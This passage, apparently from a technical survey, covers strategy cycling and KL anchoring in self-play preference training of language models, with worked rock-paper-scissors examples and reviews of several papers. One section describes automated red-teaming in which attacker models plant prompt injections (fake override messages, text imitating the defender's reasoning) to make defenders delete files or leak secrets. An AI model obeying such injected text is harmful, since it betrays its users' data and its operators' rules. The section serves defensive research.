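π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × win rate of y against π_t)

A fully solved stage of COMAL has almost the same form:

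π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(win rate of y against π_{t+1} / τ)

SPPO and a solved stage both penalise KL divergence from π_t, and equally so when η = 1/τ. But SPPO measures win rates against the old policy, while a solved stage measures them against the new one, so the policy it produces already accounts for how its opponent will change.

Starting from a reference of 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors at τ = 0.1, a solved stage gives 35-39-26. A single update against the old policy, with the matching step size η = 10, gives 99% paper, which scissors beats almost every time. Near the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, the solved stage shrinks any deviation to 17% of its size, while the single update multiplies it by the exact reciprocal, about 5.9.

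A penalty on distance from the current policy has zero gradient at that policy and resists movement equally in every direction. It therefore limits the size of each step without opposing the rotation, which makes it a trust region rather than an anchor. A fixed μ acts as an anchor because it stays in place as the policy moves, and its pull grows as the policy gets further away.

Wu and colleagues claim convergence only for the average of SPPO's policies, which is the correct claim for this kind of update. Liu and colleagues group Direct Nash Optimization and REBEL, which also approximate the multiplicative-weights step, with SPPO. These methods can still produce good models. SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 percentage points, to 28.5%, on a benchmark that corrects for response length. If the judge's preferences contain few loops, or the run ends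 before the policy has moved far around one, the lack of damping may never matter.

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) often appears alongside these methods, but it trains the model toward a fixed target. As Wu and colleagues describe it, SPIN labels human-written responses as winners and the model's own responses as losers in every round, then trains on those pairs. The human responses don't change in reply to the model, so the usual cause of cycling is absent.

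### How long a stage has to last

The anchor can be reset after every update, only once a stage is fully solved, or at any interval in between. A linear approximation for rock-paper-scissors shows the reset interval at which damping begins. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, a small deviation from the equilibrium changes as follows over 100 updates.

| Updates between resets | Deviation left after 100 updates |
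|---|---|
| 1 | 118% |
| 10 | 111% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 38% |

The crossover comes at 18 updates. For small steps it is roughly √(3/(ητ)), so a smaller step or a weaker anchor requires longer stages. Just after a reset, the policy equals its reference, so the anchor exerts almost no pull. The pull grows as the policy moves away, but a short stage ends before the pull outweighs the outward push from finite steps.

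Longer stages help only if the inner loop eventually settles. At τ = 0.01 and η = 0.1 it does not, so a stage of any length ends wherever the policy happens to be on its orbit.

Stages don't have to be solved exactly. In COMAL's three-response test, 25 updates covered only about half the distance to each stage's anchored equilibrium, yet the outer loop converged. Liu and colleagues prove convergence with approximate solutions, but their theorem requires far more precision than their test needed. The permitted error shrinks with the fourth power of the stage number, and its starting value, which depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium, is about 10⁻²⁴ nats for the three-response game. For a language model, the starting value would be too small to be meaningful in practice.

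They also say that the convergence results in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* require exact solutions, but that paper cites an appendix theorem that covers approximate ones. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a developer can't use either theorem to determine when a large model has come close enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient algorithm is known to solve the inner problem for neural networks. They give no convergence rate for the outer loop at a constant τ, and doubt that a single rate could hold for every game.

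#### When the opponent stays frozen

The language-model version of *Magnetic Preference Optimization* has a more basic gap between theory and practice. In the theory, both players learn during a stage. To save memory, the practical algorithm uses one frozen model, π_t, as both reference and opponent, and replaces it with the current policy at fixed intervals. During a stage, only the learner π changes, and it maximises its win rate against π_t minus τ × KL(π, π_t).

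The exact solution to that problem is π_t(y) × exp(win rate of y against π_t / τ), rescaled, which is the SPPO update with a step of 1/τ. Training for longer within each stage brings the policy closer to that large trust-region step, not to the anchored equilibrium, so it cannot restore the guarantee. COMAL avoids this because its inner loop draws both responses from the current policy and updates the opponent along with the learner.

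#### Keeping the original anchor as well

Nash Prox, from Tiapkin and colleagues, moves an anchor for a different purpose, which is to make the inner game easier to solve when the policy is a neural network. It keeps the penalty towards the original μ throughout and adds another towards a recent version of the policy. It still aims for the anchored equilibrium, with the same exploitability.

In the theoretical version, each outer step fixes the latest policy π_k as the additional anchor. The inner loop then runs self-play policy gradient on the game with both penalties, which together act like a single, stronger penalty towards a geometric mixture of μ and π_k. In one experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues made the moving penalty ten times as strong as the fixed one, so the combined penalty had strength 11τ. They prove that the current policy converges with high probability, without the minimum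 on τ that their analysis of plain self-play needed. However, the outer loop progresses more slowly. At that ratio, the KL divergence from the anchored equilibrium is guaranteed to fall by about 5% per outer step, down to a floor that depends on how accurately the inner loop solves its game.

In practice, they replace the separate stages with a running average of the policy's weights, which trails behind the current model. If the average followed the current model too closely, the moving anchor would become an ordinary trust region, but the fixed anchor, which COMAL lacks, would still damp cycles.

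Dropping the fixed μ also removes whatever protection it gave against the judge's errors, so converging exactly to the original equilibrium is better only if the judge's preferences are sound.

### Results with language models

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds of about 10,000 instructions each. COMAL used INPO as its inner loop and replaced the reference every six rounds, so the anchor moved only twice. The judge was an equal mixture of two reward models. A mixture of two reward models can have circular preferences, as the three types of rater did together. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, a 60:40 mixture of two rankings produces a cycle in which each response beats the next between 51% and 54% of the time, but an equal mixture of the same rankings produces no cycle.

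COMAL's final model beat every competing model, by at least 60.2% to 39.8% on Llama and 56.9% to 43.1% on Qwen. The judge that scored these comparisons was also used in training, so the results measure success at the game rather than human preference.

COMAL's advantage on Llama is hard to attribute to the moving anchor, because COMAL also switched from a weak penalty to a strong one when it first moved its reference, after six rounds. With the weak penalty, both INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated sharply from the seventh round, even though INPO had a fixed reference. Stronger penalties stabilised both methods but lowered their peak performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier post-training had made the Llama model fragile. The Qwen runs are a fairer comparison because every method kept the same penalty throughout, and there COMAL beat INPO 57.9% of the time.

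A longer experiment with Qwen2-1.5B ran for 42 rounds. COMAL and a weakly anchored INPO run were identical for the first 12, after which COMAL moved its reference and also strengthened its penalty. COMAL's best saved version beat INPO's best only 51.3% of the time, while its final version beat INPO's final version 56.8% of the time. Most of COMAL's advantage therefore came from a smaller decline late in training, which is useful but doesn't show that it had come closer to an equilibrium.

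These runs were far outside the conditions of the inner-loop theorem. Liu and colleagues kept ητ at one third, so their weak setting of η = 500 implies a τ of about 0.0007, for which the theorem allows a step of about 0.0013. The effective step was much smaller than 500, because one pass over 10,000 instructions at a low learning rate won't come close to the exact update that η = 500 describes. We can't tell from the settings how close the model came to solving each stage.

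Dropping the fixed reference did little damage to general ability over this period. Llama trained with COMAL scored 77.5 on grade-school mathematics problems, up from 77.0 for the original model, and 77.2 on a coding test, down from 79.2. It lost about three points on hard reasoning tasks.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* reports that Gemma-2B became steadily safer over three rounds of training. On one set of prompts, its harmfulness score, assigned by another model, fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and then −11.38 (lower is safer). Training on the same number of prompts without self-play brought the score to −4.18. A version with a fixed reference also did worse than the full method.

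This is weak evidence that the full method came closer to the original equilibrium. A fixed reference limits how far the model can move in total, so a moving one might win simply because it permits more change. Liu and colleagues tested that explanation by comparing COMAL with iterative IPO, whose reference moves every round and constrains the model even less, and COMAL still won. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the safety experiment, and harmlessness is close to a single scale, on which loops should be rare.

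Tiapkin and colleagues first compared Nash Prox with four other methods on a synthetic choice problem with non-transitive preferences, over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox reached the lowest exploitability in the penalised game. Online DPO diverged, and exploitability rose and fell during training for all the other methods. They take this as direct evidence that convergence needs a minimum anchor strength. That conclusion seems too strong, because exploitability in the rock-paper-scissors table rises from 0.31 to 0.42 during a process that converges.

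They then trained Gemma-3-4B and had a larger model that was not the training judge compare the results. Nash Prox beat online IPO, which has the same fixed anchor but no moving one, in 56.3% of comparisons (±1.7 points), and beat online DPO in 53.4%. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO, the two competing methods that also have convergence proofs, because each configuration would have taken around a thousand GPU-hours.

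## Whether a shared pretrained start makes the game transitive

In a transitive game, self-play can improve a model without any anchor. So if two players that begin as the same pretrained model always face a transitive game, there is little need to worry about choosing τ or when to move μ. The game may be transitive because the players are so alike that they differ only in quality, or because they start out so capable that any loops lie among weaker strategies.

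### The shared-worldview claim

Azarafrooz and Faal make the claim while defending a design choice. Other developers had avoided schemes in which the two players learn at different speeds, because such schemes are hard to tune and can be unstable. Azarafrooz and Faal call this "overthinking" for language models, since both players learned the same view of the world in pretraining. They offer no proof or separate test of that claim.

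In the LANA method, a player writes two answers to each prompt and its opponent picks the better one. The player treats the chosen answer as a stronger opponent's and the other as its own. The training signal comes from these labels, so the method needs no human ratings or separate judge.

Azarafrooz and Faal trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 prompts. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, rose from 20.84% to 22.50%. The listed uncertainty is about 1.2 points on each score, or about 1.7 on the difference, so the gain could be noise. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-it barely improved. The researchers suspect that lower-quality training data made those models judge their own answers less reliably.

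These results are weak evidence about cycling because they compare the final model with the starting one, and a policy partway round a loop can easily beat its starting point. The run was also short, with 750 batches of four prompts in one pass through the data. The Mistral and Gemma players shared a start too, so a shared start does not guarantee progress, though they may have failed to improve for reasons other than cycling. Azarafrooz and Faal's analysis shows convergence only on average, as in unanchored rock-paper-scissors, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee last-iterate convergence.

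### Similar players and local rankings

Cebra and Strang (2024) give the similarity argument a mathematical basis in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*. They study competitors with nearly the same traits, which could be a policy's parameters, and assume that payoffs change smoothly with those traits. A smooth payoff is almost linear over a small enough region. If the payoff is linear, each competitor has a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the result.

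Any set of payoffs splits into a ranked part and a cyclic part. Halving the spread of traits in the population reduces the squared size of the ranked part by a factor of four and that of the cyclic part by a factor of at least sixteen. The probability that the population contains any cycle goes to zero as the spread goes to zero.

The result requires a non-zero self-play gradient, meaning that some small change to the common policy would beat it. No such change exists at an equilibrium that mixes several strategies, such as the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors. The cyclic part can then shrink no faster than the ranked part, and loops remain however similar the players are.

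Even where the gradient is non-zero, the ranking of policies can change from one region to another. Near a policy of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, policies with more paper do better, but once training has added enough paper, policies with more scissors do better. Neighbouring policies form an almost perfect hierarchy, yet repeatedly moving to a better neighbour takes the policy in a cycle through paper, scissors and rock. Cebra and Strang's theorem therefore suggests that versions saved close together will be easy to rank, but strategy cycling concerns versions saved far apart.

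A shared start does not prevent cycling either. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the players cycled even though one policy played both sides, making them identical at every update. The size of the cycle depends on how far the starting point is from the equilibrium. Without an anchor, multiplicative weights never brings the policy closer to an equilibrium that uses every move, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) also notes. A policy that starts near the equilibrium therefore follows a small and fairly harmless orbit, while one that starts at 80% rock follows a large orbit, later playing 80% paper and then 80% scissors.

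### How close two policies must stay

A shared start would limit the damage if training never took either player far from it. Suppose that π and π′ each have a KL divergence of at most ε from μ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that either policy gives to any set of responses differs from μ's by at most √(ε/2). The two policies therefore differ from each other by at most twice that, or √(2ε). Since π′ wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, replacing one copy with π can change the win rate by no more than this difference:

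|win rate of π over π′ − 1/2| ≤ √(2ε)

At ε = 0.01, the win rate must lie between 36% and 64%. At ε = 0.125, the right-hand side reaches one half, so the bound allows any win rate.

The limit of 0.125 nats applies to the whole response, and KL divergence adds up over its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. Azarafrooz and Faal capped responses at 128 tokens, and at that length the limit averages about 0.001 nats per token. If the reference model opens half its answers with a heading, training that raises the share to 75% is enough to reach the limit. Picking the better of two samples from μ, which is about the mildest form of preference optimisation, exceeds the limit because it moves the policy by ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats.

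Pinsker's inequality also implies that a policy that beats μ in three quarters of comparisons must be at least 0.125 nats away from it. So by the time training has produced a clearly better model, the bound no longer constrains how that model fares against other versions.

A strong enough KL anchor could keep the players inside the limit. When payoffs are win rates, the anchored equilibrium is at most 1/(8τ²) nats from μ, so a τ of at least 1 keeps it within 0.125 nats. For summarisation, Munos and colleagues chose a τ of 0.008, which is 125 times smaller than 1.

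Strong loops near μ are easy to construct, although an uninformative bound doesn't prove that they exist. Suppose μ writes in three styles equally often, and the judge's preferences among them are circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. A policy that always uses one style is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, from μ. Three such policies, one for each style, form a loop in which each beats the next every time. The table gives the results for policies that only lean towards one style, counting draws as half a win.

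| Mix of styles | KL from μ, in nats | Win rate over the policy it beats | Highest win rate the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-30-30 | 0.010 | 50.5% | 64% |
| 50-25-25 | 0.059 | 53% | 84% |
| 58-21-21 | 0.127 | 57% | 100% |
| 100-0-0 | 1.10 | 100% | 100% |

Staying close to μ makes the margins smaller, but the first row still has a loop. Near the uniform policy, the excess over 50% is about half the KL divergence in nats. Margins this small may be harmless, but they are also hard to detect, since a 50.5% win rate is two standard errors above 50% only with about 40,000 comparisons.

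### Whether strong players leave the loops behind

The other reason to trust a pretrained start is that the model is already good. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that many games people play share a shape whose height represents overall strength and whose width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and at the top, where few styles remain that can counter one another. Cycles are most common at middling strength. They add that imitation learning starts an agent higher up the spinning top, where it needs less elaborate training to avoid cycles.

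"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested for the spinning-top shape by sampling around 1,000 agents in each of a set of games that included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. All the real-world games had the shape. But the paper's training experiments started from the weakest agents, so they didn't test whether a strong start avoids cycles. The paper also places well-known game-playing systems on the spinning top, but it does so by assuming that the hypothesis is true.

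They also prove that some games contain enormous loops. Two Go players could use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, look up in a prearranged table who should win, and then play accordingly. Go allows at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, enough for a loop of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A pretrained model is very unlikely to play this way, since these strategies lose on purpose to some opponents. The proof also requires a game with several moves, so it could apply to a long debate in which either side can still concede, but not to preference self-play, where each player submits one response and the judge decides.

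Whether a pretrained model starts above the widest part depends on the game. A model that writes fluent summaries may be near the top at summarisation but only a middling attacker, especially if earlier safety training taught it not to write attacks. Even among the best summaries, some readers may prefer short ones, while others prefer detailed or cautious ones, as in the example with three types of rater.

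Some games don't have this shape. In Blotto, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto players must mix more strategies as their skill grows, because strong players have to be unpredictable. Automated red-teaming somewhat resembles Blotto, since the attacker chooses where to strike and the defender has to cover every weak point. If the resemblance holds, making both players stronger could add strategy cycles.

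Even in games that do fit, loops can include the strongest players. Cebra and Strang cite programs that beat superhuman Go systems but lose to amateurs. Since the superhuman systems beat amateurs, the three form a loop. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, started from imitation of human games and kept a KL penalty towards that policy. DeepMind still trained it against a league of opponents that included agents built to exploit it. That doesn't prove that plain self-play would have cycled, but DeepMind did not rely on the strong start and the penalty alone.

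### Loops in the judge's preferences

This matters for preference self-play only if the judge's preferences contain loops. Loops are impossible with an ordinary reward model, but possible when people or language models compare responses in pairs.

Researchers disagree about how common cycles are in human preferences. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, say that human preferences are often cyclic, citing research going back to the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969. Cebra and Strang point out that voting cycles have occurred in real elections but are strikingly rare. They may disagree partly because they are counting cycles in different settings. An election offers a few options to many voters, while a model can produce countless answers to one prompt.

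Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted loops in the preferences of language models acting as judges. They gave the same prompts to sets of three models and had a judge compare the answers in pairs. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour one position. The table shows the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences broke transitivity.

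| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly ahead of two similar models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| One clearly behind two similar models | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Deciding three comparisons by coin flip would produce a loop 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was not much better than chance at avoiding loops. Xu and colleagues think it could not tell the answers apart by quality and fell back on its biases. Position bias explains only part of the problem. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that six different prompt templates for the judge had brought only limited improvement.

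With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, loops were most common when all three models were similar in strength. This counts against the shared-start argument, because players in self-play are usually similar in strength too. However, each row of results rests on only one set of models, and those models came from different developers, so they may differ more in style than two versions of one model would. A simple explanation that fits the result is that a large difference in quality decides most comparisons, and without one the judge has to rely on features that may not rank the models consistently.

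Xu and colleagues found no loops among 20 models once they averaged over all prompts. That is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for training, because a policy can respond differently to every prompt. Each prompt is in effect a separate game, and the policy can cycle on some prompts while it settles on others.

A policy also chooses among far more than three responses. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so if 4% of those sets were loops, a typical prompt would have about five loops, and at 8.5% it would have about ten. Most of them might not matter, because if one response beats all the others, self-play can settle on it despite loops among the others. The harmful loops are among the best responses, and a count over arbitrary sets of three doesn't isolate those.

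Judges can also confidently pick a winner between two responses with the same meaning. Two players with the same pretrained start are especially likely to produce such pairs. These arbitrary choices don't necessarily form loops, but they give no reason to expect a consistent ranking. *S-SPPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, says such choices often destabilise self-play and has the judge declare a tie when the meanings match.

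#### Separating ranked from cyclic preferences

Huang and colleagues measure preferences by their log-odds. If response y beats y′ with probability p, the score is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a positive score favours y. They then write it as

score = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′)

Here r is an ordinary reward, and c is a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response. Any such table of scores has exactly one decomposition of this kind, which follows from earlier game theory.

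Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on a three-response game that is mostly cyclic. Response b beats a, c beats b and a beats c, with log-odds of 2.20, 2.20 and 1.39. Averaging each response's log-odds gives rewards of −0.27 for a, 0 for b and 0.27 for c, so the ranked part favours c over b and b over a by 0.27 each. The cyclic part is 1.93 on every comparison and accounts for about 96% of the sum of squared log-odds. A judge that gives each response a single reward would learn a weak preference for c and miss the cycle.

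Human and model preferences are unlikely to be that cyclic. Huang and colleagues trained a judge with both reward and cyclic parts, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. With Gemma-2B-it as the base, it beat both a plain reward model and an earlier model built around cyclic preferences by 1.23%. The gain was especially noticeable on questions where several answers are about equally good.

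This is only modest evidence for loops, because a tie is not a loop and a judge with more outputs may fit the data better for other reasons. The small gain also suggests that a single score already captures most of what this benchmark measures. Measuring the size of the learned cyclic part on real prompts, especially among the best responses, would test for loops more directly than benchmark accuracy does.

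They also trained language models against the new judge. Their method starts with the ranked part and gradually adds the cyclic part, so that the model learns general quality before the harder preferences. The best model reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares models in pairs, and beat SPPO models trained with either of the other judges. Because the schedule and the judge both changed, we can't tell how much each contributed. The benchmarks also don't measure whether the policy stopped cycling.

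### A human start with and without an anchor

Researchers can test the two halves of the argument separately in the board game Diplomacy, because they can train a neural network to imitate human games and then use it as a starting point, as a fixed anchor, or as both. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and all move at once. In the no-press version they cannot talk, but they still need to cooperate through their moves.

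Starting from human imitation was not enough to keep agents near human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attempt to train agents further with reinforcement learning after imitation, in which cooperation broke down. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared several training methods and found that unanchored agents drifted away from human play as training went on, including one, DNVI, that had started from human imitation.

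Bakhtin and colleagues trained their own agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with a KL penalty towards a fixed imitation policy throughout. They randomly varied the penalty's strength to represent players who stick to human habits to different degrees. The table shows average scores against a varied population of other agents. An equal share of each game would be 14.3%, and each score has a standard error of one percentage point.

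| Agent | Human start | What limited drift during training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | No | Nothing | 13% |
| DNVI | Yes | Nothing | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Yes | Self-play kept using the original network to propose moves | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | | KL penalty towards human imitation | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | | KL penalty towards human imitation | 29% |

Starting from human data added about two points over training from scratch, barely more than the uncertainty. Continuing to use the original network to propose moves added five more. The Diplodocus agents, which were trained with the KL penalty, scored almost twice as much as DNVI. They also used the penalty when searching for moves during play, which could account for some of their lead, but DNVI still did far worse in a separate comparison where all agents used the same search settings.

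Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game pitting one agent against six people. Among the 43 players with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players. The tournament does show that anchored agents play well with people. Because DNVI did not take part, the evidence on start versus anchor comes from the games between agents.

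An anchor matters less when the model isn't being trained, because errors can't build up. Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, leaves the imitation network unchanged and adds the KL penalty only to a search at each turn. The search considers up to 30 moves that the imitation network finds likely. In a mixed pool of agents, the imitation network alone scored 7.9%, search without a penalty 31.3% and piKL 32.9%. Most of the strength came from searching among plausible moves, and the penalty added little. Search with a weak penalty also predicted human moves about six percent better than search without one, so staying closer to human play did not reduce strength.

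A pretrained language model provides a similar filter because it rarely samples nonsense. But each self-play update changes the filter by changing which responses the model samples next, just as DNVI's training changed its proposals.

#### What carries over to language models

The Diplomacy results support the narrow conclusion that starting from a pretrained prior doesn't keep a policy near that prior when rewards pull it away, but a KL penalty can. This doesn't depend on board games, and language models can drift in the same way during training.

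The results don't show that a human start or an anchor prevents strategy cycling. DNVI may have scored poorly because it learned conventions that other players didn't share, even if it never cycled among strategies. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, where cooperation has no value, DORA reached superhuman strength with no human data. Preference self-play and most attacker-defender games also have two players with largely opposed goals. The need to fit in with human partners may therefore explain much of the anchor's advantage in Diplomacy but very little of any advantage in those games.

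Bakhtin and colleagues prove that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game use their method, the players' current policies converge to the anchored equilibrium, even though each player sees only a sample of its opponent's moves. Their results come from a seven-player game, which the proof does not cover. The proof also assumes a list of possible moves, as the earlier convergence proofs do.

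In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used piKL to estimate the value of moves in Diplomacy, with an older imitation network as the anchor, and fine-tuned a language model towards the resulting anchored policy. The model chose orders for one unit at a time, which avoided listing every combination of orders. It outperformed Cicero, Meta's earlier Diplomacy agent, with 1.5% as much training data. This shows that a language model can learn a good approximation of an anchored policy that another system has computed. But DipLLM learned from a fixed dataset and never trained against a changing opponent, so its training could not have cycled.

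## What training runs show about cycling

Strategy cycling can happen only while both players keep learning. The scores developers usually log during such training are a poor way to detect it.

### How to detect a cycle

Suppose an attacker and a defender take turns training. Each new attacker reaches a 90% success rate against the current defender, and the next defender cuts that to 10%. The logged success rate goes 90, 10, 90, 10, whether the attackers keep finding new attacks or alternate between the same two.

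A cross-play matrix separates the two cases. If every attack is new and the defenders remember how to stop the old ones, attack success looks like this, in percent:

| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Attacker 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the players alternate between two attacks and two defences, it looks like this:

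| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Attacker 2 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Attacker 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Attacker 4 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

The training log contains only the pairings played during training, such as attacker 2 against defenders 1 and 2, and their results are identical in both tables. Six of the other nine cells differ. For example, attacker 1 fails against defender 2 in the first table but succeeds in the second, because the second table's defender 2 can no longer stop the old attack.

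Two attackers and two defenders form a loop if each attacker beats only the defender that stops the other attacker. The first table has no loops, and the second has 16 among its 36 possible sets of four. If coin flips decided every result, about one set in eight would be a loop.

When versions of a single model play one another, the smallest loop has three members. In a set of three without a loop, exactly one version beats both of the others. So for n saved versions,

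number of loops = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s(s−1)/2

where s is the number of other versions that a given version beats, and the sum runs over all versions. Ten versions make 120 sets of three. If the versions can be ranked, s runs from 9 down to 0 and there are no loops. If half of them beat five others and half beat four, there are 40 loops, the most possible.

Three versions of equal strength form a loop by chance a quarter of the time. A loop is therefore evidence of cycling only if each of its margins exceeds the sampling error, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 comparisons.

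A useful matrix also needs several saved versions per turn and more than one full turn. In the rock-paper-scissors example with η = 0.1, a full turn took about 109 updates. A developer who saved the policy every 109 updates would see almost no change, because each version would come from nearly the same point in the turn. If the developer instead saved it every 10 updates but stopped after 40, the versions would form a perfect ranking, because within half a turn every later policy beats every earlier one.

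Researchers can also test for cycling with fewer matches by playing only the newest version against all the earlier ones. Under steady progress, the newest version wins every match. In a cycle, it beats some old versions and loses to others, so its average win rate is near 50%. A model that has stopped changing also averages near 50%, so the individual results are needed to tell the two apart.

### GPT-Red's attackers and defenders

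Wallace and colleagues provide the best evidence of nearly transitive play between language models. In each round of training, the defender gets an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and the attacker gets a goal, such as making the defender delete files or leak a password. The attacker can edit only content that an outsider might control, such as one search result or the body of an email. It can try drafts on the defender, read the responses and revise before submitting a final attack.

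Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for them. A valid attack goes into the defender's task, and the defender continues from there. The attacker earns reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and for finishing the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

The evidence on cycling comes from smaller controlled runs, not from the run that produced GPT-Red. In these smaller runs, a high-priority message sets rules for the defender, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to make the defender break those rules. The attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained only to be helpful, and the defender started as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series.

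The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly as the defender learned to stop one attack and the attacker moved on to another. Wallace and colleagues regard this as healthy learning, but rotating between old attacks would produce the same dips. Their cross-play test is much more informative. On one of these tasks, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. Such an attacker has no reason to return to an old strategy, so the two models cannot be cycling among the saved versions.

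The attacks also changed in a consistent order. Early attackers wrote simple messages claiming to override the system's instructions. More complex attacks appeared only later, including text that imitated the defender's reasoning so that the defender would treat it as its own.

A defender could forget how to stop old attacks even as attackers improve. Wallace and colleagues tested defenders separately and found that their robustness to held-out attacks rose roughly monotonically during self-play. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against a frozen attacker. However, average robustness across many attacks could rise even if a few old ones had started working again.

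Results from OpenAI's later models show that a defender can learn from a strong attacker, but they don't show that two models avoid cycling when both are learning. Wallace and colleagues collected attacks from several earlier training runs and tried them on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was more robust to every category, resisting 95.9% of the fake-reasoning attacks compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reports in the accompanying announcement that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive OpenAI model. However, GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red's own training had finished, so the two were not learning at the same time.

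#### What could explain the result

Play may be nearly transitive largely because the attacker can test drafts. In the second table above, an attacker that could try both attacks on each defender would beat all four defenders, and the loop would disappear. Letting the attacker adapt to its opponent therefore makes a ranking more likely, whatever model the attacker started from.

General improvement could also hide cycling, because the early attackers were poor and large gains in skill may have outweighed any cyclic differences between versions. Cycles might become visible only when those gains slow. The matrix also shows results for a whole task, so the players could cycle through strategies on some prompts while the overall success rate kept rising.

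Neither the paper nor the announcement mentions a KL penalty or a reference policy. OpenAI may have used one without reporting it, but the result is not evidence that a KL penalty prevents cycling. It is relevant only to the effect of starting from pretrained models, and it doesn't test the claim about a shared starting model because the attacker and defender in the controlled runs began as different models.

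The final GPT-Red run is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues say that its defenders trained simultaneously, but their description of the run refers to a suite of past defender models, up to GPT-5.5. If those defenders were frozen, the two sides could not have kept adapting to each other. The researchers also mixed in ordinary post-training tasks to preserve the attacker's general abilities, which could limit its drift even without a KL penalty.

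### Recurring questions in R-Diverse

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging case, in which a Challenger model learns to write mathematics questions and a Solver model learns to answer them. Both start from the same pretrained model, and each is frozen while the other trains. The Challenger earns the most reward when the Solver's most common answer appears in half of its attempts, which suggests that the question is difficult but not impossible. The Solver earns reward for matching its own majority answer.

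R-Zero, an earlier method, penalises the Challenger for writing similar questions within a batch, but not for repeating questions from previous rounds. Li and colleagues report that this leads to "cross-iteration mode cycling". To measure repetition, they found the three earlier questions most similar to each new one and asked GPT-4o whether the new question essentially duplicated any of them. The share of R-Zero's questions judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the run.

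The Solver also got worse. With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. The 8-billion-parameter model declined less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed well above its starting score of 49.2.

These results show that a shared pretrained start does not guarantee lasting improvement, but they are weaker evidence of cycling. The duplicate rate compares new questions with those from all earlier rounds combined, so it would also rise if the Challenger narrowed to a few types of question and stayed there. R-Zero's questions did become more alike within each round, which fits narrowing. In a cycle, a type of question would disappear for a while and then return. Comparing new questions with each earlier round separately could reveal that pattern.

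The measure also tends to rise even if the Challenger never changes, because the collection of earlier questions grows every round and a close match becomes easier to find. The absolute rates are probably too high as well, because the judge is told to count two problems as duplicates if they need the same core technique, and to favour "duplicate" when in doubt. The benchmark scores may also be falling because the Solver trains on its own majority answers, some of which are wrong.

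#### The remedy and its cross-play results

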